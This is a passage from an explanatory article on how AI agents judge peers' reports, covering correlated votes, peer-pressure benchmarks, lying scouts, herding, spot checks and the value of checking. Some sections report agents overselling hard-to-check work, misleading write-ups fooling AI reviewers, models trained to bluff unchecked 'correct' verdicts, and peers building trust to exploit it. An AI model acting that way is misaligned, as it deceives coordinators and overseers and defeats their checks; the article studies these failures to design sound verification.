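| One vote per base model | 0.716 | 0.976 | 0.586 | 0.879 |
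| Best agent, chosen with known answers | 0.823 | 0.976 | 0.801 | 0.905 |

On MMLU, sharing votes clearly beat majority vote. In a larger test of 10,000 MMLU questions, the advantage was smaller but still statistically significant (0.707 against 0.674). On the other three benchmarks, sharing votes did not differ significantly from majority vote.

Dawid-Skene did worse than a simple vote on MMLU because it treated agreement among the Llama agents as evidence that they were reliable. Its answers matched the most common Llama answer on 98.8 per cent of questions, and that answer was right only 47 per cent of the time. It ranked the weak Llama agents highest, and its ranking of all the agents had a correlation of −0.62 with their true accuracy, compared with +0.94 for the best version of Berti-Equille's method. The standard loop beat majority vote on simulated agents with independent errors,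 so the loop itself did not cause the poor result on MMLU.

Nearly all the improvement in answers came from the weights. A single weighted vote scored 0.717 on MMLU, about the same as the full loop. Repeating the loop without the weights lowered accuracy from 0.624 to 0.513.

A coordinator may not know which base models its peers use, so Berti-Equille also grouped agents by how often they gave the same answer. This recovered the five MMLU families from the answers alone. A third version was meant to detect agents that shared mistakes, but it used the loop's own current answers to decide what counted as a mistake. It failed when Berti-Equille added a large group of artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer, because that answer was treated as correct. The same circularity arises when a listener uses an unchecked belief to judge the people who could correct it.

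### When discounting copies makes things worse

The correction helped on MMLU because the largest group was weak. Berti-Equille also tested many smaller, random combinations of the 13 agents. On MMLU, sharing votes beat majority vote in 98 per cent of combinations whose largest group was not the most accurate, typically by 10 percentage points. When the largest group was the most accurate, sharing votes did worse than majority vote in 84 per cent of combinations, typically by 3 points.

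Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent showed the same effect. Majority vote rose from 0.612 to 0.808, while the method that shared votes stayed at 0.71 to 0.72. The copies brought hardly any new evidence, but they gave a good agent more weight against weaker ones. If the coordinator knew each base model's accuracy, it could give the best one more weight without the copies. Discounting corrects for repeated evidence, but the coordinator can't use it to decide which group to trust.

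Berti-Equille tested two measures for telling the two situations apart without known answers. The first was how often the largest group's most common answer matched that of the other agents, and the second was how often discounting changed the majority's answer. Across all the benchmarks, neither was much better than guessing, so a coordinator with only unverifiable reports can't tell whether the correction will help.

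Choosing the single agent that did best on 20 questions with known answers beat every method of combining answers on MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA. On MMLU, the chosen agent scored 0.805, compared with 0.711 for one vote per base model. On SciQ, nearly every agent was already right, so there was little to gain.

The models were small and ran on local computers, and every question had a fixed list of answers. Berti-Equille suggests that larger models may be less redundant, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Agents searching for security flaws could also make a different pattern of errors than they would on an exam. Still, the results show that ranking agents by agreement alone can nearly reverse the correct order.

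### What to ask about a peer's origin

To judge how much agreement is worth, a coordinator needs to know where each conclusion came from.

| Question | How the answer changes the count |
|---|---|
| Which base model, and which version, does the peer run on? | Treat peers on the same model as one group, even if they have different names or instructions |
| Did the peer do the work, or did another agent tell it the result? | Trace the result to its origin and count it once |
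| Which other verdicts had the peer seen before it reached its own? | Ask for the result it had before seeing them, or give little weight to its agreement |
| Which tools and documents did it rely on? | Expect shared errors if several peers used the same faulty scanner or outdated document |

A peer may not know which model it uses or where a claim came from, or it may give false answers, so system records are better evidence where they exist. The company that runs the agents can record which model each one uses, and message logs can show who told whom. If these records are missing, the coordinator can look for peers that agree unusually often, but some will agree because they are both right. In Berti-Equille's simulation with independent agents, grouping them by agreement lowered accuracy from 0.992 to 0.983.

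Suppose six peers report "no fault found" for the payment update. If the coordinator treated their reports as independent, it would put the chance of a flaw at about 1 in 12,000. It then learns that one peer only repeated another's report and that three of the other five run on the same base model, which leaves roughly three separate searches. The chance of a flaw is about 1 in 220 if those three searches have unrelated errors, and 1 in 16 if they share all their errors.

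## How do current AI agents weigh their peers' claims?

Language models do not always reason deliberately about their sources when they read a peer's message, the way a coordinator does when it traces six reports back to three separate searches. The message is one part of the model's input, and its effect on the answer depends on the model's training and instructions. Researchers measure this effect by asking a model the same question with and without peers' messages, or by changing what the peers say.

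### Copying when success is visible

Copying should be easiest when an agent can see both what its peers did and what they earned. He, Kuhlman and Deng tested this in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), using a game that Mason and Watts had given to people in 2012. Sixteen players search a map of 101 by 101 points for a hidden peak worth 100. In each of 15 rounds, every player picks a point and collects its value. Before picking again, players see their own past choices and payoffs and those of three neighbours.

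In the study by He and colleagues, sixteen copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, played the game. The study compared them with the people in the original experiment and with two statistical programs called Bayesian agents. These programs estimate the whole landscape from the payoffs observed so far and pick the most promising point. A choice counted as copying if it fell within three units of a neighbour's choice in the previous round.

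| Player | Choices that copied a neighbour | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language model told to start at a random point | 86% | 0.42 |
| Bayesian agents | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |
| People | 54% | 0.69 |

The language model copied more than people did, but players that copied a lot earned only slightly more than players that copied little. Among the Bayesian agents, heavy copiers earned much more than light copiers. He and colleagues conclude that the model mostly imitated its neighbours' positions and gave too little weight to their payoffs.

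The correlation is only indirect evidence for this, because it compares players rather than individual choices. It doesn't show how often the model copied its most successful neighbour. The measure also counts a player as copying if it stays where it was and a neighbour happens to be there too.

This could easily happen, because the model picked the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 opening moves. When sixteen players all pick the same point, they learn only the value of that point. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which 18 of 30 agents that started building a game at the same time gave their code branches the same name.

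Adding one sentence telling the model to choose its first point at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, more than three times the effect of rearranging who could see whom. The share of games in which a group found a point worth at least 99 varied with how rugged the landscape was. It was 25 to 54 per cent without the sentence, 62 to 76 per cent with it, and 91 to 99 per cent for the Bayesian agents.

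By the last round, the language model's players were only two or three units apart on average, while people were still about ten units apart. Mason and Watts believed people's partial and imprecise copying helped their groups by keeping them exploring. The new experiment can't show whether people would have beaten the model, since the two studies used different landscapes. It also tested only one model with one set of instructions.

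### Peers that agree and peers that object

In most cases relevant here, an agent sees its peers' answers but not whether they were right. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this situation called KAIROS. A model first answers 3,000 questions alone. The test estimates the model's confidence by running it repeatedly with random parts of its network disabled and measuring how much its answers vary. The model then gets each question again in a quiz, where it also sees other players' answers and a record of earlier rounds.

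The researchers script each peer's answer based on the model's own. Some peers support the model's answer, and others push the most tempting wrong alternative. A third kind gives an implausible wrong answer if the model was right and the correct answer if the model was wrong.

Song and colleagues call the share of right answers that a model keeps its resistance, R, and the share of wrong answers that it corrects its utility, U. If a model is right on a share p of questions when alone, its accuracy among peers is

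p × R + (1 − p) × U

For example, a model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100, keeps 70 per cent of them and corrects 25 per cent of its 40 mistakes ends with 42 + 10 = 52. Song and colleagues found a net loss like this in the five small models they tested, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The models kept 64 to 74 per cent of their right answers, and larger models kept more.

The peers' record also mattered. The table shows results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, split by whether the peers had agreed with it in earlier rounds.

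| What the peers did | Outcome measured | Never agreed before | Always agreed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported its right answer | Kept the right answer | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Pushed a tempting wrong answer | Kept the right answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Pushed an implausible wrong answer | Kept the right answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Gave the right answer when it was wrong | Corrected its mistake | 67.1% | 72.5% |
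| Supported its wrong answer | Corrected its mistake | 9.2% | 2.9% |

The model gave up nearly half of its right answers, even for implausible alternatives, when peers with a perfect record of agreement objected. Its confidence stayed much the same whatever the peers' record, so a reader could not use it to tell how far trust in a peer had swayed the model.

Song and colleagues call this record "trust", but it measures a peer's agreement with the model rather than its accuracy. The model is therefore using a form of belief-based updating. This is partly reasonable, because a peer that always agreed with the model was right as often as the model, and a peer that never agreed was wrong every time the model was right. But deferring to a peer most of the time would be justified if the peer were more accurate than the model, and even perfect agreement can't show that.

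The test also makes its peers unusually poor guides. Song and colleagues pick each peer's behaviour at random from the three kinds. Only a supporting peer is right if the model was right, and only the third kind is right if the model was wrong, so a peer has a one in three chance of being right whatever its record. A model that is usually right would do better to ignore such peers. KAIROS therefore shows that these models are too easily swayed by unreliable peers, but not how much they would gain from reliable ones.

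After training on examples of correct responses, the small Llama model accepted the right answer from peers 94.5 per cent of the time, up from 44.1 per cent, but models trained this way could become worse at handling tempting wrong answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded models for correct final answers, worked better. The best version averaged 65.6 per cent alone and 60.7 per cent among peers. Prompting models to be confident and to question their peers gave 52.4 per cent among peers, and in most models it widened the gap between working alone and working with peers.

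### Judging the record before reading the answer

A peer's track record is more useful if it reflects accuracy. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave small models two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. The models saw both peers' answers to five earlier questions and then to a new one. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for answering the new question correctly.

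The researchers then tested what the models had learned. In one test, the peer with the perfect record got the new question wrong and the other peer got it right, so a model that relied on the record should have done much worse. In another test, both peers were wrong.

When it could read the peers' reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B answered 86.5 per cent of mathematics questions correctly under normal conditions and 81.1 per cent after the swap. It had therefore learned to choose between the peers' current arguments and largely ignored their records. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7 per cent, compared with 64.9 per cent for the same model trained to work alone. When both were wrong and it saw only their answers, its accuracy was 5.4 per cent.

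To remedy this, Zhou and colleagues divide the task into two steps. The model first reads only the history and writes an assessment of each peer. It then gets that assessment, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. Because it judges the peers before seeing their new answers, it can't favour whichever peer gives the most persuasive one.

Small models also received a separate reward for naming the reliable peer in the first step. With both changes, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 86.5 to 100 per cent on both mathematics and programming when it could see the peers' reasoning. When it saw only their answers, it rose from 73.0 to 81.1 per cent on mathematics and from 75.7 to 89.2 per cent on programming. Without the separate steps, the extra reward lowered accuracy on mathematics from 73.0 to 62.2 per cent, because a model that read everything at once learned to pick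 out the reliable peer from clues in the current answers.

A harder test used four peers and questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects. One peer always gave the right answer, and the other three deliberately gave wrong ones. The table shows how often each model was right when it saw only the peers' answers. The last column gives the results when the peer with the good record was wrong.

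| Model | Alone | Peers, no history | Two-step method | Two-step method, trusted peer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

Models gained between 3 and 13 points by judging the record first. But when the trusted peer was wrong, every model did worse than it would have alone. Zhou and colleagues treat this drop as evidence that the models use the record. The drop also shows what a peer could gain by building up trust and then exploiting it, a danger they acknowledge. GPT-5-mini lost relatively little, perhaps because it checked the trusted peer's answer against its own knowledge.

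### What does the history reveal?

The histories in these experiments contain questions and the peers' answers, but don't show which answers were right. In one example, four peers give four different dates for the first day of spring in the United States, one of them 21 March. Unless a model already knows the date, it learns very little about which peer was right.

The method therefore depends on the agent's own knowledge, like the other methods for judging sources without outcomes. On MMLU-Pro, the models identified the reliable peer in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Flash did so in 92.5 per cent of cases, but Qwen 3-8B did so in only 40 to 42 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The weaker model has more to gain from a reliable peer but is less able to recognise one. The preschool children who trusted whoever had named a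 ball correctly had an easier task, because they already knew what a ball was.

A reliable peer is much easier to recognise when peers are either always right or always wrong. An agent can then identify the reliable peer with certainty if it knows the answer to just one of the five old questions. If it has a 40 per cent chance of knowing each answer, it will know at least one 92 per cent of the time. Real peers are less clear-cut. If one is right 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, the better peer will have more correct answers after five questions only 64 per cent of the time, even if the agent knows every answer.

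Zhou and colleagues also tried a more natural group of peers: Gemini 3 Flash and three much weaker models, all trying to answer correctly. When models saw only the peers' answers to MMLU-Pro questions, the two-step method with an explicit choice of the most trustworthy peer changed accuracy by between −2 and +11 points, compared with having no history. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse with the method. The researchers suspect that Gemini 3 Pro had little to learn from the strongest peer because the two knew much the same things.

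These comparisons are imprecise because the tests contained only 90 MMLU-Pro questions and 40 GPQA questions. A 2-point difference on MMLU-Pro is two questions. The general pattern is more convincing, since most of the models improved. A designer could try the two-step method without training by having an agent write down how much it trusts a peer before it reads the peer's new report.

### Catching a liar from overlapping reports

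An agent that lacks the knowledge to grade its peers can still compare what they say about the same thing. In an experiment by Anthropic, a Claude model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it could not see. Four scouts gave partly overlapping reports on parts of that world. One scout lied about things that mattered to the decisions, at a rate the researchers fixed in advance. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable.

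Suppose three scouts report the speed of traffic on the northern road. Two say 40 kilometres an hour and one says 80. A listener that can't see the road can still infer that the third scout is probably wrong, and treat that scout's report on the southern road with caution even if nobody else has seen that road.

Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules, one that averages every report and one that drops a scout's reports as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to ideal performance, and their ranking was the same in four scenarios. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

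This result is encouraging for an agent that never learns how its decisions turned out. But the liar was always alone, so agreement between two scouts reliably exposed it. An agent may face far more than the four sources in this design, and some may collude to tell the same false story. If just two liars agreed on a false speed for the northern road, the rule for dropping scouts would drop an honest scout who contradicted them. The same would happen if two honest scouts shared a base model and misread the same sign.

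The coordinator with the payment update can't use this method yet, because only one peer has searched the code. It would first have to ask another peer to search part of the same code, which takes time and computing resources.

### When the lone dissenter is right

Sometimes the source that disagrees with all the others is the one to believe. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts known to the whole group point to the wrong choice, while facts known only to individual members point to the right one. For example, four people considering a house might all know that it is cheap, sunny and close to the station, while only one of them knows that its foundations are cracking.

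Anthropic gave tasks like this to groups of four agents running on the same model. The agents discussed a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes. Most agents in a group voted for the right option about 85 per cent of the time with Claude Mythos 5, and between 17 and 36 per cent of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could understand the evidence once they had it.

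If a majority means at least three of the four votes, four agents tossing coins would choose the right option 31 per cent of the time. Most of the models therefore did about as well as coin tosses, or worse. A group can fail because the agent with the important fact does not mention it or does not press the point once the others seem to agree, or because the others hear the fact but give it too little weight. Human groups fail in the same ways, according to the research that Anthropic compares its results with.

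Anthropic argues that making agents more or less sceptical overall can't fix both this problem and the problem with the lying scout. Agents that discounted anyone who stood alone would reject the scout's lie, but they would also ignore the person who knows about the foundations. Agents that believed lone dissenters would listen to that person but would also believe the scout.

An agent instead needs to consider whether the peers who don't support a claim saw something that contradicts it or had no chance to look. In an invented example, three scouts are each right 90 per cent of the time, and a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed. If all three look at the bridge, and two say it is open and one says it is closed, the chance that it is closed is 10 per cent. If only one scout looks and says it is closed, the chance is 90 per cent, even though the lone scout's claim and reliability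 are the same in both cases.

Trusting everyone less does not solve the problem either. If the listener assumed that each scout was right only 60 per cent of the time, it would put the probability that the bridge was closed at 40 per cent with all three reports and 60 per cent with one. Both estimates would be less accurate, because the listener would discount good evidence along with bad.

Mythos 5 was the strongest model in both experiments, which suggests a more capable model can avoid both mistakes. But the experiments tested only Anthropic's own models. The scouts also followed a script, so a liar that adapted to the listener could be harder to catch.

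People also have institutions that help them decide whom to believe. Anthropic mentions courts, which discount witnesses with something to gain but protect a lone witness, and reputations, which discourage manipulation because people risk losing them. An agent often starts work with no reputation to lose and with peers that don't remember it.

### Do agents follow the crowd?

Small errors in weighing peers can grow when thousands of agents respond to one another. In the experiment where agents recommended songs, Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each population's recommendations moved from those of agents that chose independently. The average distance was about nine times as large as among people when agents saw only each song's recommendation count, and about four times as large when the list was also sorted by popularity.

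Models without step-by-step reasoning herded two to three times as much as reasoning models. When songs were listed by popularity, GPT-5 herded about as much as people did, while the small Gemma 3 4B herded more than eight times as much as people. Models with higher scores on a general index of ability tended to herd less (a correlation of −0.85 for ordered lists). Agents also herded less when they could examine 12 songs instead of four.

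An agent that has seen only the titles is sensible to follow the count, because earlier agents had read the lyrics before recommending a song. However, agents still judged popular songs more favourably after reading the lyrics themselves. The experiment gave them no reason to be accurate, and all the agents in a population ran on the same model, so a group of different models answering a question with a correct answer might behave differently.

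In some other settings, agents copy too little. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, calls the evidence on herding unsettled. It cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. Copying others can be the most profitable choice for a trader, and in those cases instructions to maximise profit could induce the agents to herd. Trading agents with private information may be harder to sway than agents that have seen only a list of song titles.

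Discussion can also help agents find the truth. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied more than 10,000 communities of language model agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. Discussion made the communities more accurate on mathematics questions, because agents with the correct answer had the most influence. On political statements, which had no correct answer, discussion often moved opinions to the political right. A sound mathematical argument is probably easier for a peer to check than most claims, so the mathematics result may apply less well to reports such as "no fault found".

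Recent models often check a peer's claim when they can. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes groups of coding agents that shared a message board. When one agent posted a diagnosis of a problem, the others typically inspected the code or the test themselves before they endorsed it or changed course. The researchers had planted no false claims in these runs, so the result shows that the agents tend to check claims, but not that they can resist deception. It also doesn't show what the agents would do with a claim they could not check.

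### How the pattern compares with people and animals

People tend to give advice too little weight, even when they know the adviser is good. The AI results show no such consistent bias. The small models in KAIROS gave too much weight to poor peers, while the trading agents gave too little to the crowd. Instructions can also change how much an agent copies. In the map game, a single added sentence about the opening move raised the rate of copying from 77 to 86 per cent. A designer would therefore have to measure an agent's credulity for each model and task rather than apply one fixed correction.

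Animals and young children often use a record of past reliability without prompting. Sticklebacks relied on their own experience when it had been consistent and recent, and four-year-olds compared how often two people had been right. Zhou and colleagues' small models had comparable information but mostly ignored it until the researchers made them judge it separately. Larger models could identify the reliable peer in most cases when asked. Anthropic similarly observes that its own models understand in the abstract that sources have incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but don't reliably act on this unprompted.

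Differences between individuals also protect human groups. When people copy imperfectly or stick to their own opinions, some of them keep looking elsewhere, and the group may discover that its favourite answer is wrong. Sixteen copies of one model that all start at the centre of the map have much less variety. In the map game, giving agents different starting points restored some of it, but the copies still ended up closer together than people did.

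These comparisons between species and machines are rough because the experiments differed in other ways besides their participants. Hashemi and colleagues say that a human experiment with the same songs and procedure is needed to rule out the possibility that those other differences explain why their models herded more than people.

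## When should an agent pay to check, and how far do a few checks carry?

An agent will accept some wrong claims from its peers, however carefully it weighs them. Checking reduces these errors but takes time and money, so the agent needs a way to decide which claims are worth checking.

### What is a check worth?

In the database example, the peer's report of "done" left the coordinator 73 per cent confident that the move was complete, so the report had a 27 per cent chance of being wrong. The coordinator must now decide whether to send customers to the new server. Suppose it loses 10 points if it switches too early or if it waits when the move is complete. If it follows the report, its expected loss is 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 points. A perfect check would prevent this loss, so the coordinator should check if doing so uses up 1 point. If it would lose only 3 points for a mistake, the check would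 save 0.81 points, which is less than the point it uses up.

This expected saving, before subtracting the price, is the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) uses the idea to decide when an AI agent should ask its user a question, and traces it to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966).

A check has value only if its result could change the decision. For example, the coordinator's own quick test of the database is right 70 per cent of the time. If the result is "not complete", the coordinator's confidence falls from 73 to 54 per cent, and switching is still the better choice. If the result is "complete", the case for switching is stronger. The coordinator would switch either way, so the test has no value for this decision, even if it is free.

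An agent can also decline to act. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to ship a parcel to an address it stored sixty days ago. If the parcel contains routine documents, the agent should send it without checking. If the contents are valuable, it should confirm the address first, and keep the parcel if it can't.

Wang and colleagues prove that as mistakes become more serious, the best choice can change from acting to checking, then to declining. If the check is imperfect, mistakes can become so serious that even a reassuring result would not justify acting, so the agent should decline without checking.

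They also built a program that chooses checks in this way. In a benchmark of simulated tasks, it spent 34 per cent less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and its decisions were just as safe. In another benchmark it saved 21 per cent, but completed slightly fewer tasks.

Checking a peer's report can also help an agent decide how much weight to give that peer's later reports. Suppose half of all new peers are right 90 per cent of the time and the other half are guessing, so a newcomer's report has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. If an agent loses 3 points for a mistake and 1 point for a check, checking a single report saves 0.9 points on average, slightly less than the point lost by checking.

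But if the check shows that the report was wrong, the newcomer is probably guessing, and the chance that its next report is wrong rises to 43 per cent. Relying on that next report would lose 1.3 points on average, so checking it for 1 point saves 0.3 points. There is a 30 per cent chance that the coordinator will need to do this, so the original check is worth at least another 0.09 points for each later report. That makes the original check worthwhile if the coordinator expects two or more later reports.

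### Choosing what to check

In a spot check, the coordinator verifies a small sample of a peer's reports to estimate how reliable the rest are. The coordinator should choose the sample at random and keep the peer from knowing which reports it includes. Otherwise the peer could be careful with only those reports, and their accuracy would not be evidence of how reliable the others are.

Projects that run calculations on volunteers' computers have used random checks for years. *SETI@home* (2025) describes one that searched radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life. The project originally sent every job to two computers and accepted a result only if they agreed, which halved its computing power. Later, it gradually exempted computers that had returned several verified results in a row, but still repeated some of their jobs at random. A computer that failed a check lost its exemption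 until it had returned several valid results.

*BOINC* (2019), an account of the software behind the project, adds that the chance of repeating a computer's work as a check falls towards zero as its run of verified results grows. The method keeps errors rare even when some volunteers are malicious. It is less suitable for a peer that might build trust in order to tell one very damaging lie, because it checks the most trusted peers least often.

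Random checks are more likely to catch a peer that cheats often. If the coordinator checks a tenth of all reports, a peer that sends one false report has a 90 per cent chance of escaping, while a peer that sends 20 has a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰). In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta analysed a project that bans any volunteer it catches and discards all their results. If 5 per cent of volunteers are saboteurs, everyone does 50 jobs, and the project checks a tenth of the results, Sarmenta's formula implies that no more than about 0.4 per cent of accepted results will be wrong on average. If saboteurs can leave after 20 jobs and return under new names, the limit rises to 2.5 per cent.

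Discarding earlier results works for a project that hasn't used them yet. The coordinator can't undo a release that thieves have already exploited, so it should check important reports more often than a tenth of the time.

**Planted tasks.** The coordinator can also give a peer tasks whose answers the coordinator already knows. This can make honest work worthwhile for the peer. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows this using the example of students who grade one another's essays. Rewarding the students for agreeing with one another may not work, because they can all base their grades on something easy to see, such as an essay's length.

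A simpler scheme compares some of the grades students give with a teaching assistant's and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Careful, honest grading can then be a student's best choice whatever the other students do. Gao and colleagues prove that this scheme needs fewer trusted grades than the schemes they examined that also reward agreement between students. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes a scale for comparing such schemes, where a score of 1 means as good as checking every task and 0 means as good as paying at random.

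The coordinator can check fewer tasks if it plants updates that contain flaws more often than real ones do. In the payment example, a peer that searches properly correctly judges about 91 per cent of updates, and one that always writes "no fault found" correctly judges about 80 per cent. Suppose a peer gets 100 points for each correct answer on a checked task, and searching takes effort worth 2 points. Searching raises its expected reward on a checked task by 11 points, so the coordinator must check at least 18 per cent of tasks to make searching worthwhile. If half of the planted updates contain flaws, the peer that searches would be right 85 per cent of the time and the other peer 50 per cent. Searching then adds 35 points, and planted tasks need to make up only about 6 per cent of the total. This works only if the peer can't tell planted updates from real ones.

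If nobody knows the answer, another agent can repeat the work. It should run on a different base model and not see the original report. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents as office coworkers, AI judges sometimes approved work that had failed a concrete check. In 39 per cent of these cases, the judge described the action that had failed the check and called it correct.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher's April 2026 account of working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes a similar problem. Separate AI reviewers helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them that an agent had succeeded when it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the researcher had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. A reviewer given only the code and the question at least can't be misled by the write-up.

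A peer can make its report easier to check by attaching evidence. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) presents a way to confirm that an agent used the prompt, model and settings it declared. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes that agents attach their reasoning in a structured form that others can partly audit. Like a search log, such evidence helps others judge the work but may not reveal what the work missed.

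### How much do twenty clean checks prove?

Suppose the coordinator checks 20 of a peer's reports at random and finds no mistakes. If 14 per cent of the peer's reports were wrong, the peer would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 20 checks (0.86²⁰). The coordinator can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 14 per cent of the peer's reports are wrong.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general formula for small trials of new treatments in which no patient is harmed. After n clean checks, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is

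1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean checks | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no problems. But the 14 per cent error rate is an upper limit, not the most likely figure. After 20 clean checks, the beta method described earlier gives an average estimate of 1 wrong report in 22. The coordinator should use that average for a single decision, and the upper limit to judge how much it could still learn from further checks.

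Twenty clean checks are even weaker evidence about rare cases. If the coordinator checks 20 updates at random and a fifth of all updates contain flaws, only about four of the 20 will be flawed. By the same formula, a peer that found all four could still miss up to 53 per cent of flaws. This is another reason to plant flawed updates.

### Does a good record carry over to work nobody can check?

This arithmetic assumes that the checked reports are a random sample of the reports the coordinator wants to rely on. If some claims can never be in the sample because nobody can check them, the coordinator has to assume that the peer is as reliable about those claims as about the others.

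Berti-Equille's test using 20 questions with known answers suggests that a short record can predict reliability on similar work, but those questions came from the same benchmarks as the ones the agents then had to answer.

Most of the evidence suggests that agents overclaim more when their work is harder to check. Smyth and colleagues' agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler tasks, and Advani's rarely did so where the customer could see the result.

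The researcher at Redwood Research also saw the most overselling on tasks that were large, difficult or hard for a program to check and, like Smyth and colleagues, suspects that training causes it. The researcher thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on similar tasks, but expected it to persist where even experts disagree about the answer. This is one person's experience, and newer models may behave better.

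An experiment with small models shows how training could cause the problem. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge short Python programs. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input that made the program fail, which a test could confirm. It could also answer "correct", and the training rewarded that answer without checking it.

If an unchecked "correct" earns b, a working example of a failure earns r, and the model finds one with probability p, then honesty about a buggy program pays better on average only if

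p × r > b

One of the models started with a p of 0.735, so a working example had to earn at least 1.36 times as much as an unchecked "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. After training, no model above the threshold bluffed on most problems, while many below it bluffed at least 80 per cent of the time. In one of the logic settings, the researchers could still read the right answer from the internal activity of models that had learned to bluff, so they had not simply lost the ability to tell.

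Setting the reward for finding bugs too high caused the opposite problem. When looking for a bug earned three times as much reward on average as answering "correct", both code models labeled about half of all correct programs as buggy.

The experiment's rewards were designed to allow bluffing, so it doesn't show how often commercial models learn to bluff. But it does show why a peer's reliability when it reports a flaw is a poor guide to its reliability when it reports none. A coordinator that tested a bluffing model's bug reports could find most accurate, even though the model's "correct" verdicts were almost worthless.

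No study can directly measure how reliable agents are about claims that nobody can ever check. Researchers can get closer by using claims that the coordinator would struggle to check but somebody else can. For example, engineers could give a peer old versions of the payment code that contain serious flaws discovered only months later. If the peer finds 95 per cent of planted flaws but only half of these real ones, the coordinator should use the lower figure for new updates. Such cases are scarce, though, and a peer that succeeds in three tries out of three could still have a failure rate of up to 63 per cent.

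### Do AI agents buy the right checks?

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, an October 2026 benchmark by Chu and Huang, tests whether models check a partner when they should. It contains 324 scenarios in 23 categories, such as resolving conflicting advice and dividing up work. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on a partner, test it or help it. The instructions state every probability and cost, so the researchers could calculate the best action at each stage exactly.

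The table shows how often each of the seven models chose the best action at all three stages. The other columns cover 74 scenarios that begin with a choice about testing a partner. A test was worth its price in 42 of these scenarios, and no test was in the remaining 32.

| Model | Best choice at all three stages | Bought a test not worth its price | Skipped a worthwhile test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 of 32 | 0 of 42 |
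| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 of 32 | 0 of 42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 of 32 | 2 of 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 of 32 | 4 of 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 of 32 | 2 of 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 of 32 | 8 of 42 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 of 32 | 5 of 42 |

Sol's result shows that a current model can make these decisions almost perfectly when it has all the numbers. The other models bought 108 tests that were not worth their price, including 61 that would not have reduced later losses even if they had been free.

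In one scenario, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior colleague who might supply useful information. The result would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average, so buying the test raises the total expected cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Six of the seven models, all but Sol, bought it. Gemini then made the best choice at each later stage, so anyone who saw only those choices would have missed the waste.

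Some models also missed chances to learn about partners from ordinary work. In another scenario, a team can reserve the routes recommended by two advisers or follow one adviser alone. Reserving both costs slightly less at first (1.837 against 1.860), but the team learns only whether at least one route worked. If it follows one adviser, it learns whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected total cost over three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681. In the 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Sol always chose the more informative option, Sonnet chose it once, and Haiku never did. Yet Sonnet paid for an explicit audit in all seven comparable cases where that was the best choice.

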